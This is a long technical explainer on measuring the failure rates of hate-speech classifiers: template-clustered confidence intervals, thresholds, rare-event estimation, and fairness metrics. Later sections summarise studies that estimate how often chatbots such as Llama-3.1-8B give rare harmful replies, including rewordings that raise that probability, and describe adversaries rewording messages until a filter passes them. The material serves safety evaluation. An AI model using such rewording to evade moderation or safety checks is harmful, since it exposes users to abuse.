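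### Weighting failures by severity

Raji and colleagues' testers work from a list of possible failures, which comes from a standard safety engineering procedure called failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers compile the list from earlier research, documents and interviews with the people who built the system, then look for ways to prevent each failure. Raji and colleagues add a chart that rates each risk high, mid or low according to how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. Failures that are both likely and dangerous get the highest priority, but Raji and colleagues give no rule for comparing frequent but minor failures with rare but severe ones.

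The severity ratings come from a separate assessment of how the system could affect people's lives. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical products. A smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth can annoy or exclude customers. A tool that screens reports of child abuse can do much more harm, since a false positive may separate a family that could have recovered and a false negative may leave a child to be injured or killed. A 5% error rate would therefore be much more serious in the screening tool than in the photo booth.

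"Severity" sometimes means something different in commercial tools. Robust Intelligence's *RIME overview*, the documentation for a testing platform, describes a severity score that combines a failure's effect on the model's performance with how common the failure is in the customer's reference data. Other things being equal, a rarer failure gets a lower score, however much harm it would do. This score can help an engineer find what is lowering average performance, but it is a poor guide to rare and malicious inputs.

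To turn severity into a single number, testers can give each behaviour *i* a weight *wᵢ* and calculate

weighted failure rate = sum of (*wᵢ* × failure rate on *i*) / sum of *wᵢ*

The weights given to different failures can determine which classifier scores best. In Röttger and colleagues' results, the BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets missed 12.8% of direct threats and flagged 79.4% of neutral mentions of a group. The one trained on 100,000 tweets missed 24.1% of the threats but flagged only 41.3% of the neutral mentions. On these two behaviours, the first model has the lower weighted failure rate only if missing a threat counts as more than about 3.4 times as bad as flagging a neutral mention. Testers who can't agree on exact weights can report this break-even ratio instead, which may be easier to agree on. They should also keep the most severe failures out of the sum, so that many small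 improvements can't offset one of them.

Raji and colleagues call the choice between false positives and false negatives "a question about values" that an organisation can't answer without stating its own. They recommend an internal review board that includes independent experts and members of marginalised groups, who may notice harms that developers overlook. They also warn that auditors inside a company share its interests. A moderation company, for example, may lose customers over false alarms but hear little from people who left after receiving threats. Developers who set the weights for each type of error after seeing the results can choose ones that favour the product, so it is safer to set and publish the weights beforehand.

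### Uncertainty when cases share a template

One of HateCheck's spelling tests has 140 cases, seven for each of 20 templates, and the BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets got 83 of them right, or 59.3%. For *n* independent cases and a pass rate of *p*, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of cases to another, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error here is 4.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 51% to 67%.

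But the writers made the 140 cases from only 20 sentence templates. If the seven cases from each template always passed or failed together, the test would contain only 20 independent results. The margin of error would be 21.5 points, and the interval would run from 38% to 81%.

The truth usually lies between these extremes. Let *m* be the number of cases per template, and let ρ be the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if cases from one template are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always agree. Sharing templates multiplies the variance by the design effect:

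1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ for two benchmarks of language models. It was 0.74 for school maths problems that shared a template and 0.037 for programming tasks that shared a software repository. These values would have the following effects on the spelling test:

| ρ | Design effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8.1 points |
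| 0.037 | 1.2 | 9.0 points |
| 0.74 | 5.4 | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 7.0 | 21.5 points |

In the spelling test, 83 is not a multiple of seven, so cases from one template did not always get the same result. This BERT model also did worse on cases about women, so the group named in a sentence affected the results too.

Qiu also directly measured how much a language model's score on 100 maths problems varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each.

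With case-by-case results, testers don't have to guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term to the usual variance for every pair of cases from the same source. If *s* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s̄* is the average, the formula is

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

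where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different cases *i* and *j* that share a source. On three real benchmarks, the clustered standard error was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary one.

Resampling by template is an alternative that works for almost any score. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides software for it. For the spelling test, a program would:

1. Draw 20 templates at random from the original 20, allowing repeats.
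2. Include all seven cases each time it draws a template, and calculate the accuracy.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This method needs a reasonable number of templates. In Qiu's experiment, intervals from resampling contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. Intervals that treated the problems as independent contained it 92%, 69% and 51% of the time, respectively. For a test with very few templates, Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results and using that estimate to widen the ordinary interval.

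Perfect scores need a different formula for uncertainty, because the ordinary standard error is zero and resampling can't produce any failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that ordinary intervals are generally too narrow for small tests, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. When all *n* cases are correct, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is *n* / (*n* + 3.84). Perspective correctly classified all 140 threats phrased as recommendations. The lower end is 97% if those cases are independent, but 84% if they amount to 20 independent results.

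When two classifiers are given the same test, many of the same cases are usually difficult for both. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each case and then the standard error of those differences. On the spelling test, the two BERT models scored 59.3% and 47.9%, a gap of 11.4 points. Treating the models' results and all the cases as independent gives a margin of error of 11.6 points, slightly more than the gap, so the gap could be due to chance. Pairing the results by case would probably narrow the margin, but allowing for shared templates would probably widen it.

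### Testing many behaviours at once

The more functional tests a suite has, the more likely it is that at least one will show a difference by chance. Suppose a developer retrains a classifier, compares the old and new versions on 29 behaviours, and counts a difference as real if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two versions were equally good. If the versions are equally good on all 29 behaviours and the tests are independent, the developer has a 77% chance of counting at least one difference as real.

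Chandrahas's software offers two corrections. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/29, the next with 0.05/28 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the *k*th smallest p-value with *k* × 0.05/29 and treats every result up to the last one that meets its limit as a finding. It allows some false findings but is designed to keep them to about 5% of all findings on average.

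Chandrahas applied Holm's method to nine language models' published scores on an exam of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were significant before correction for all 36 possible comparisons, but not after. Those three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points.

Holm's method suits a public claim that one classifier is better than another at a particular behaviour. It may discard too many real faults for a developer who is trying to find them. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is a better filter for that purpose, especially if the developer can write new cases to check each suspected fault.

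### How a threshold can reverse a ranking

Suppose classifiers A and B both take a suite of 200 hateful cases, and the tester also runs them on 10,000 harmless comments from ordinary traffic:

| Threshold | A misses | A flags wrongly | B misses | B flags wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 20 (10%) | 800 (8%) | 50 (25%) | 100 (1%) |
| Set to flag 8% of harmless comments | 20 (10%) | 800 (8%) | 30 (15%) | 800 (8%) |
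| Set to flag 1% of harmless comments | 80 (40%) | 100 (1%) | 50 (25%) | 100 (1%) |

At a threshold of 0.5, classifier A misses far fewer hateful cases than classifier B, but it also flags eight times as many harmless comments. A is still better if the service can tolerate a false positive rate of 8%, but B is better if it can tolerate only 1%. A score of 0.5 can mean different things in different classifiers, so using the same threshold for both doesn't make the comparison fair. Testers should choose a false positive rate that the service could accept, set each classifier's threshold to match it, and then compare the misses.

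Röttger and colleagues had to choose cut-offs for the commercial services they tested. They counted a Perspective score of at least 50% as hateful, and a different cut-off would have changed its balance of misses and false alarms. SiftNinja rated hate as mild, bad or severe, and they counted all three as hateful, so a lower cut-off could not have raised its low catch rate.

The harmless comments used to set the threshold should come from ordinary traffic. A suite's harmless cases are deliberately confusing, so a threshold that flagged only 1% of them might miss most of the hate. The sample of harmless comments must also be large. In a sample of 1,000, a false positive rate of 0.1% is a single comment, so one odd example could determine the threshold.

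### What pass mark should a release test set?

Raji and colleagues don't specify what level of performance is acceptable, though they note that safety engineers usually set a level of risk below which they will tolerate a failure. For critical aircraft systems, the standard is at most one failure per billion hours of use. No hand-written suite could demonstrate a failure rate close to that low. Gardner and colleagues recommend that test writers decide in advance what result would satisfy them, which also stops a developer from lowering the passing mark after a bad result.

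A release test could set different passing thresholds for different levels of severity. For direct threats, it might require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 90%, at a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary traffic. For milder failures, it might require only that the new version is not clearly worse than the old one. Robust Intelligence's platform similarly separates results that trigger a warning from those that trigger an alert.

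The pass mark also determines how large the test must be. If all the cases from a template pass or fail together, the test needs 35 templates to put the lower end of the Wilson interval above 90%, even when the classifier gets a perfect score. It needs 73 for 95% and about 380 for 99%. A classifier can't meet any of these marks on a test with 20 templates, however many groups the writers put into the slots. Such a test can still block a release, because a few confirmed failures on direct threats may be enough to show that the classifier isn't ready.

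## Can a test suite show how often a classifier will fail in use?

A test suite alone can't show how often a classifier will fail in use, because the classifier's failure rate on the suite depends on which inputs the testers chose. To estimate failures in use, testers must also find out how often each kind of input arrives, or sample inputs from the service's traffic in a way that lets them correct for sampling bias.

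### Weighting each failure rate by frequency

Leaving the harm *c* out of the earlier formula for expected harm gives the failure rate in use. For kinds of input that don't overlap, each with frequency *pᵢ* and error rate *eᵢ*,

failure rate in use = sum of (*pᵢ* × *eᵢ*)

A suite provides only the failure rates *eᵢ*. Suppose a hate speech detector fails on 80 of 200 hateful compliments, or 40%. If such comments make up 1 in 50,000 of all comments, they add 0.4 / 50,000, or 8 failures per million. A service that handles 10 million comments a day would have 80 of these failures daily. If the true frequency is 1 in 5,000, it would have 800. A tenfold error in the frequency therefore causes a tenfold error in the estimated number of failures, and adding cases to the suite doesn't reduce it.

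The frequency is usually harder to estimate than the failure rate. If the 200 cases are independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 33% to 47%, which corresponds to 6.7 to 9.4 failures per million. To estimate the frequency, somebody has to read random comments and count the hateful compliments. A sample of 500,000 comments would contain about 10 of them, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18. That uncertainty alone widens the range to between 4 and 15 failures per million.

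The calculation also assumes that the detector fails on real hateful compliments as often as on the ones in the suite. Testers who deliberately wrote difficult cases will probably overestimate the failure rate. And the sum leaves out any kind of input that nobody thought to list, however often the classifier gets it wrong.

### What a clean sample rules out

Testers don't need a list of the kinds of input if they draw inputs at random from the traffic and check the classifier's decision on each one. Each kind then appears at its natural frequency, whether or not anyone knows about it. The drawback is that testers have to check many inputs.

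If the classifier fails on a share *p* of inputs, the probability that *n* independent inputs contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A tester who sees no failures in *n* inputs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval from the previous section gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.84/*n*, because it allows for error in both directions. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 inputs with no failures, and ruling out 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million. At ten seconds per input, checking 300,000 takes more than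 800 hours.

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier missed two injuries in 100,033 ordinary passages, so their test rules out only miss rates above about 1 in 16,000 passages.

Most classifiers make ordinary errors far too often for a sample to contain none, so the rule is mainly useful for one severe failure at a time, such as letting through a direct threat. The inputs must also be drawn independently from the traffic in question. A set of 300,000 cases made by filling in templates doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a sample of last year's comments if the traffic has since changed.

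Even a test with hundreds of thousands of trials can be too small to find a rare failure reliably. For *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 training attempts, the median robot fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester who ran it 300,000 more times would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall, so finding even one fall reliably would take more attempts than training did.

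### Drawing more failures and reweighting them

With importance sampling, testers can estimate the failure rate from fewer inputs. They draw from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reduce the weight of each failure to compensate.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that input *x* arrives in use, and let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of *P*(*x*)*F*(*x*) over all inputs. Now choose another distribution, *Q*, that favours inputs likely to cause failures. Multiplying and dividing by *Q*(*x*) changes nothing:

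sum of *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*) = sum of *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the average value of [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*) when inputs come from *Q*. Testers can therefore draw *n* inputs from *Q*, give each failure the weight *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*), add up the weights and divide by *n*. If *Q* makes an input 1,000 times more common than it is in use, a failure on it gets a weight of 1/1,000. This method works as long as *Q* gives some probability to every input that can occur in use and cause a failure.

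Suppose a detector fails on 40% of hateful compliments, on 20% of hateful comments that use new code words, and on nothing else. The testers draw 1,000 comments, mostly of the two difficult kinds:

| Kind of comment | Share of traffic | Number drawn | Weight of a failure | Failures | Adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful compliments | 0.002% | 400 | 0.00005 | 160 | 8 per million |
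| New code words | 0.01% | 400 | 0.00025 | 80 | 20 per million |
| Everything else | 99.988% | 200 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate of 28 failures per million is correct. A random sample of 1,000 comments would have had only about a 3% chance of containing a failure.

Now suppose the testers don't know about the code words. They draw 800 hateful compliments and 200 comments from everything else, where code words appear at their natural rate of about 1 in 10,000. They find about 320 failures, all on hateful compliments and each with a weight of 0.000025. They estimate 8 failures per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 7.3 to 8.7, although the true rate is still 28 per million.

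In about one of every 250 repeats of this test, a code word that fools the detector would turn up among the 200 other comments. Its weight of 5 would push the estimate above 5,000 per million. The estimate still averages 28 per million over all repeats, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But a tester who runs it once will almost always get a figure that is much too low, with a narrow interval that doesn't reveal the error. The only sign of the problem is that so few other comments were tested. By the 3/*n* rule, 200 of them without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1.5% (15,000 per million) for that group.

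The ideal *Q* would contain only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in use. Every draw would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate. Nobody can build this *Q* without already knowing the failure rate, so researchers try to approximate the distribution.

The best method for finding failures can differ from the best method for estimating how often they occur. Cohen (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, works out the difference for sequences of independent symbols. The quickest way to find a plausible example is to search for the most probable individual failures, while an accurate estimate has to cover the failures that together account for the most probability. For example, one failing comment might occur once in 10 million, while 1,000 variants of another each occur once in a billion. The single comment is the most likely individual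 failure, but the variants together cause ten times as many failures.

### Early work on classifiers and simulated agents

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability that a classifier fails on inputs from a specified range. Earlier verification methods checked whether the range contained any failure at all. An estimate is useful because a developer may be able to accept a small risk but not prove that it is zero.

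They avoided importance sampling because it works poorly when inputs have many dimensions, and used multilevel splitting instead. This method needs a number that shows how close an input comes to causing a failure, such as the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its nearest rival. It then works in rounds:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and keep the tenth that come closest to failing.
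2. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy in small random steps, refusing any step that takes it back below the cut-off.
3. Repeat with a stricter cut-off each time until at least a tenth of the inputs fail, then multiply the fractions together.

If eight rounds each keep a tenth of the inputs, and 30% of the inputs in a ninth round fail, the failure rate is 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or 3 per billion.

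Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exhaustive checks had already shown that the network could break 172 of 500 rules about its behaviour on particular ranges of inputs. Plain random sampling, with 10 billion draws for each rule, found no violation for eight of the 172, as the 3/*n* rule would predict for violations rarer than about 1 in 3 billion. Splitting found violations of all 172, and a typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On image classifiers, including one with about 2 million parameters, the estimates from splitting matched those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for both methods to work.

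However, these probabilities depend on the distribution that the researchers chose. For images, they added random noise to one photograph at a time, with every permitted change equally likely. The result is the share of altered versions of that photograph that the classifier gets wrong. Users' photographs aren't randomly altered copies of a test image, so this share doesn't measure how often the classifier will get them wrong.

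Uesato and colleagues applied importance sampling to agents, programs that take a series of actions, in simulated driving and in the humanoid task. To find a good *Q* without waiting for rare failures, they used records of earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed more often during training. They trained a network on these records to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, then tested those conditions more often and reweighted the results. The table gives the number of attempts needed. The figures for the searches are medians over five agents, and the estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

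| Goal | Random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one crash | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor made finding a failure 198 times more efficient for driving and 3,100 times more efficient for the humanoid, but it improved the efficiency of estimating the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34, respectively. Estimating the rate requires a representative set of failures rather than a single bad starting condition.

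The method depends on weak and strong versions failing in similar ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor overlooks some conditions, the estimate will often be too low. They suggest also running ordinary random tests and using the estimate from those if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

Their sampling procedure is also practical for classifiers because it doesn't require a formula for *P*(*x*), which nobody can write down for real comments. It draws a starting condition from the ordinary distribution and keeps it with a probability that depends on the predicted risk. A moderation team could do the same with its logs. Suppose a detector passes nearly all of 10 million comments a day, and a second model marks 50,000 of the passed comments as suspicious. Reviewers then check 1 in 100 of the suspicious comments and 1 in 1,000 of the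 rest.

If the team finds 5 misses among the 500 suspicious comments, each represents 100 misses a day, for an estimate of 500. If it finds none among the roughly 9,950 others, the miss rate there could still be as high as 0.03% by the 3/*n* rule, which would add about 3,000 misses a day. Reporting only the estimate of 500 would therefore leave out most of the possible misses.

### Estimating rare decisions over random inputs

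Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in text. They used small models with one, two or four layers. Each model always chose the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), so it worked like a classifier with 48,262 classes. They drew the inputs at random and estimated how often the model would choose a particular token.

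They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code and random Spanish words. They picked target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. That many inputs would produce only about four examples of the rarest events, so those reference values are rough.

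Two of their methods used importance sampling, shifting the inputs towards tokens that raised the target's score. Two others recorded the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to rarer values, without searching for an input that produced the target. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. Importance sampling was the most accurate on average, followed by QLD. The simpler extrapolation was barely better than guessing a constant.

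Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is useful because it can work when no search finds a failure. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. But treating the outputs as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs and were less impressed with importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, it often found no input that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had handled zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference values. Someone testing a real classifier couldn't do that, because the test is meant to find those values.

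Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the activations. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was more accurate than QLD on two of the three models and about as accurate on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimates may be preferable when deciding whether to release a classifier. Parulekar and Liu's method relies on a simplified statistical model of the activations, and some of its estimates were far too low where that model fitted badly.

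These methods transfer to classifiers because the randomness is in the inputs, but the input distribution is hard to specify. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, so they could calculate *P*(*x*) exactly, but people don't write comments that way. They suggest using a generative model to define the distribution instead. This would estimate the failure rate on the model's comments, which could differ from the rate on users' comments, especially for slang and evasions that the model rarely generates.

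### Estimating a model's own random outputs

Several papers from 2026 instead estimate the probability that a chatbot will give a rare harmful reply to a fixed prompt. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply many times and a harmful one once.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five models on 313 harmful requests, using another model to judge the replies. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. The researchers also estimated the probability of a harmful reply by altering each model's activations to make it less safe, sampling replies from the altered version, and reweighting them. This required 10 to 20 times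 fewer samples than plain sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead and estimated the probabilities of events as rare as 1 in a billion. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token, because they could calculate its true probability another way. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate on a small model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

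Yang and colleagues also point out that, during training, the altered model used in importance sampling can concentrate on the easiest ways to produce the event and neglect others. The neglected ones then hardly ever appear in the samples, so the observed weights look stable while the estimate is too low. Their method monitors the weights during training and adjusts for instability, but they warn that this can't show whether the samples cover failures nobody has seen.

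Two other approaches also sample more heavily near the event. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many replies in parallel, pause at intervals, copy the unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the event, and drop some of the others. Each copy gets a share of the original's weight, so the estimate stays unbiased without a second model.

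*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Its method repeatedly rewrites the end of a reply and combines samples from several distributions, each biased towards the rare event by a different amount. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

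| Study | What varies at random | Does the estimate transfer directly to a classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | Inputs | Yes, they tested classifiers |
| Uesato and colleagues | Starting conditions and events during the run | Yes, with inputs in place of starting conditions |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | Yes, if testers can specify the input distribution |
| Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Dorman and colleagues | Outputs for one prompt | No |

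An ordinary classifier gives the same comment the same decision every time, so there is no randomness to measure. A guard model is an exception if it writes its verdict as text and chooses the words partly at random. Testers could estimate how often such a model gives the wrong verdict on one prompt, but they would still need to know how often prompts like it arrive.

The result for one prompt may also be a poor guide to the results for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues asked a language model to reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of replying harmfully was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

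They therefore added a step to account for how risk varies between prompts. If a share *G* of prompts has a risk no higher than some limit, the probability that at least one of *n* random prompts exceeds the limit is 1 − *G*ⁿ. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted this probability well for the other 70%. But they had split the requests at random, so both parts came from the same distribution. A service's future prompts may differ more from its test prompts.

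### What changes when opponents choose the inputs

All of these estimates assume that *P*(*x*) stays the same between the test and the period being predicted, but an opponent changes it on purpose. Suppose the detector misses 8 hateful compliments per million comments, as estimated. Then somebody finds one wording that gets through and posts it 10,000 times in a day. On a service with 10 million comments a day, this adds about 1,000 failures per million, 125 times the estimate, even though the detector hasn't changed.

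Improving the classifier also affects accidental and deliberate failures differently. If retraining cuts the failure rate on hateful compliments from 40% to 4%, accidental failures drop from 8 to 0.8 per million. An opponent who keeps rewording a message until it passes will need about 25 tries on average instead of 2.5, assuming that each try is independent. After that, the opponent can send the successful wording as often as before, so retraining may not make deliberate failures much rarer.

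Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may be the wrong one when inputs come from an effective adversary. The distance to the nearest failure may then matter more than how common failures are. Random sampling can also completely miss the failures an adversary exploits, because the adversary can use inputs that the chosen distribution would almost never produce.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution that gives some probability to any input that might arrive. If the failure rate were lower than the probability of the least likely input, the classifier could not fail on any input, so in principle testing could rule out every attack. But a 20-word comment with ten possible choices for each word has 10²⁰ versions. If all are equally likely, testers would have to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10²⁰, while the rarest events in the language model studies had probabilities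 of about 1 in 10⁹.

Even without a fixed frequency, testers can calculate how many failures an assumed attack would cause. If hateful compliments rose to 1 in 1,000 comments and the detector still missed 40% of them, it would fail 400 times per million comments. Records of past campaigns can suggest how large such a rise might be. But opponents who test their wordings first will send only those that pass, so the suite's 40% miss rate will no longer apply. The detector will miss nearly all of these messages until it is updated, and the same campaign will cause about 1,000 failures per million comments.

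## What do group fairness metrics measure, and what do they leave out?

A failure rate for a whole service is an average over all its users, so it can be low even if one group gets most of the errors. Group fairness metrics can reveal this by comparing a classifier's average decisions or error rates between groups. But each group's rate is also an average, so two groups can have the same false positive rate even if the classifier blocks everything that members of one group write in a particular way.

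### Three common definitions

Let *Y* be the correct class of a post and *Ŷ* the classifier's decision, with 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless, and let *A* be the group. For any two groups *a* and *b*, the definitions are:

Demographic parity: *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*)

Equal opportunity: *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *b*)

Equalised odds: equal opportunity, and *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = *b*)

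Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group's posts, whether or not the flags are correct. Equal opportunity requires it to catch the same share of each group's hateful posts. Equalised odds also requires the false positive rates to match. Testers usually report the difference between the groups' rates, which is zero when the definition is met.

A decision of 1 usually means approving a loan in lending but removing a post in moderation. In moderation, the two conditions of equalised odds therefore protect different people. Equal true positive rates protect the targets of hate, and equal false positive rates protect people who write harmless posts.

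Demographic parity can conflict with accuracy. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had people label online comments for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. About 28.4% of the comments mentioning homosexual people were labelled toxic, compared with 13.7% of those mentioning women. A perfect detector would flag these same shares, so it would satisfy equalised odds but miss demographic parity by nearly 15 percentage points.

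Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor generally performs differently for groups whose data differ. For instance, if one group's harmless posts include more borderline cases, any detector will probably flag a larger share of them. A performance gap between groups is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the developers could have built a fairer classifier.

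Equal rates don't prove that a classifier works well, either. A classifier that flags posts at random satisfies all three definitions. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) used a random classifier as a baseline for measuring demographic parity in four commercial moderation services. Google's Cloud Natural Language service came closest to that baseline.

### The author's group and the group a post mentions

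A loan decision concerns one applicant, but a comment may mention groups its author doesn't belong to. Error rates grouped by the author's identity can therefore lead to different conclusions than error rates grouped by the identities mentioned. For example, a detector that wrongly flags a straight man's comment about gay rights silences a straight author and removes a harmless mention of gay people.

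Researchers usually measure mentions of identity groups because these are visible in the text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) point out that demographic information about authors and readers is often unavailable, so they compare comments by the identity terms they contain, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

They also distinguish a biased score from an unfair outcome. Suppose a model gives a high toxicity score to every comment containing "gay". If a website removes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss subjects where the word comes up. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word may appear sooner than others. If the website publishes reviewed comments in batches, the bias may not affect authors.

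Achara and Chhabra say they are concerned about unfair treatment of users from minority groups, but four of their five datasets record the groups that comments mention. All four services had their largest gaps on comments about sexual orientation, and OpenAI's service did worst. These gaps show how the services treat comments that mention gay or bisexual people, not comments they write. Some of the gap may also be correct, because the share of toxic comments differs between these identities.

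### How equal rates can hide a complete failure

Suppose a detector produces these results for two groups of authors:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Hateful posts caught | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| All posts flagged | 130 of 1,100 (11.8%) | 130 of 1,100 (11.8%) |
| Posts with reclaimed slurs flagged | None posted | 50 of 50 (100%) |
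| Other harmless posts flagged | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 0 of 950 (0%) |

All three definitions hold exactly. But group A's false positives are scattered over many kinds of post, so an author in that group loses an occasional harmless post. Group B's false positives are all of its posts with reclaimed slurs, so authors who use those words lose every post that contains them, while the rest of the group loses nothing.

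Like overall accuracy, a group's false positive rate is an average weighted by how common each kind of post is. For group B this is

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 0% = 5%

The detector makes no errors on group B's other posts, which offsets its complete failure on one kind. If reclaimed slurs made up 0.5% of the group's harmless posts, blocking all of them would raise the group's false positive rate by only half a percentage point. An auditor who tolerates a two-point gap could therefore miss a complete failure on any kind of post that makes up less than 2% of a group's harmless posts.

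The same limit applies to more sophisticated audits. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, measure the largest difference in average decisions between any two groups. Disparities among very improbable inputs hardly affect this number, as they note, so estimating it more precisely won't reveal them.

A functional test with a few dozen reclaimed slurs would expose the failure. The example is realistic, since SiftNinja wrongly flagged every HateCheck case for four of the five reclaimed slurs.

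### How a test suite can create a gap

A suite can also show a gap between groups when the classifier treats them alike. Suppose a detector flags 5% of neutral mentions and 60% of harmless posts that quote hate in order to condemn it, whichever group the post mentions. Testers write 100 harmless cases about each of two groups, but in different proportions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mentions | 80 cases, 4 flagged | 20 cases, 1 flagged |
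| Quoted hate | 20 cases, 12 flagged | 80 cases, 48 flagged |
| False positive rate | 16% | 49% |

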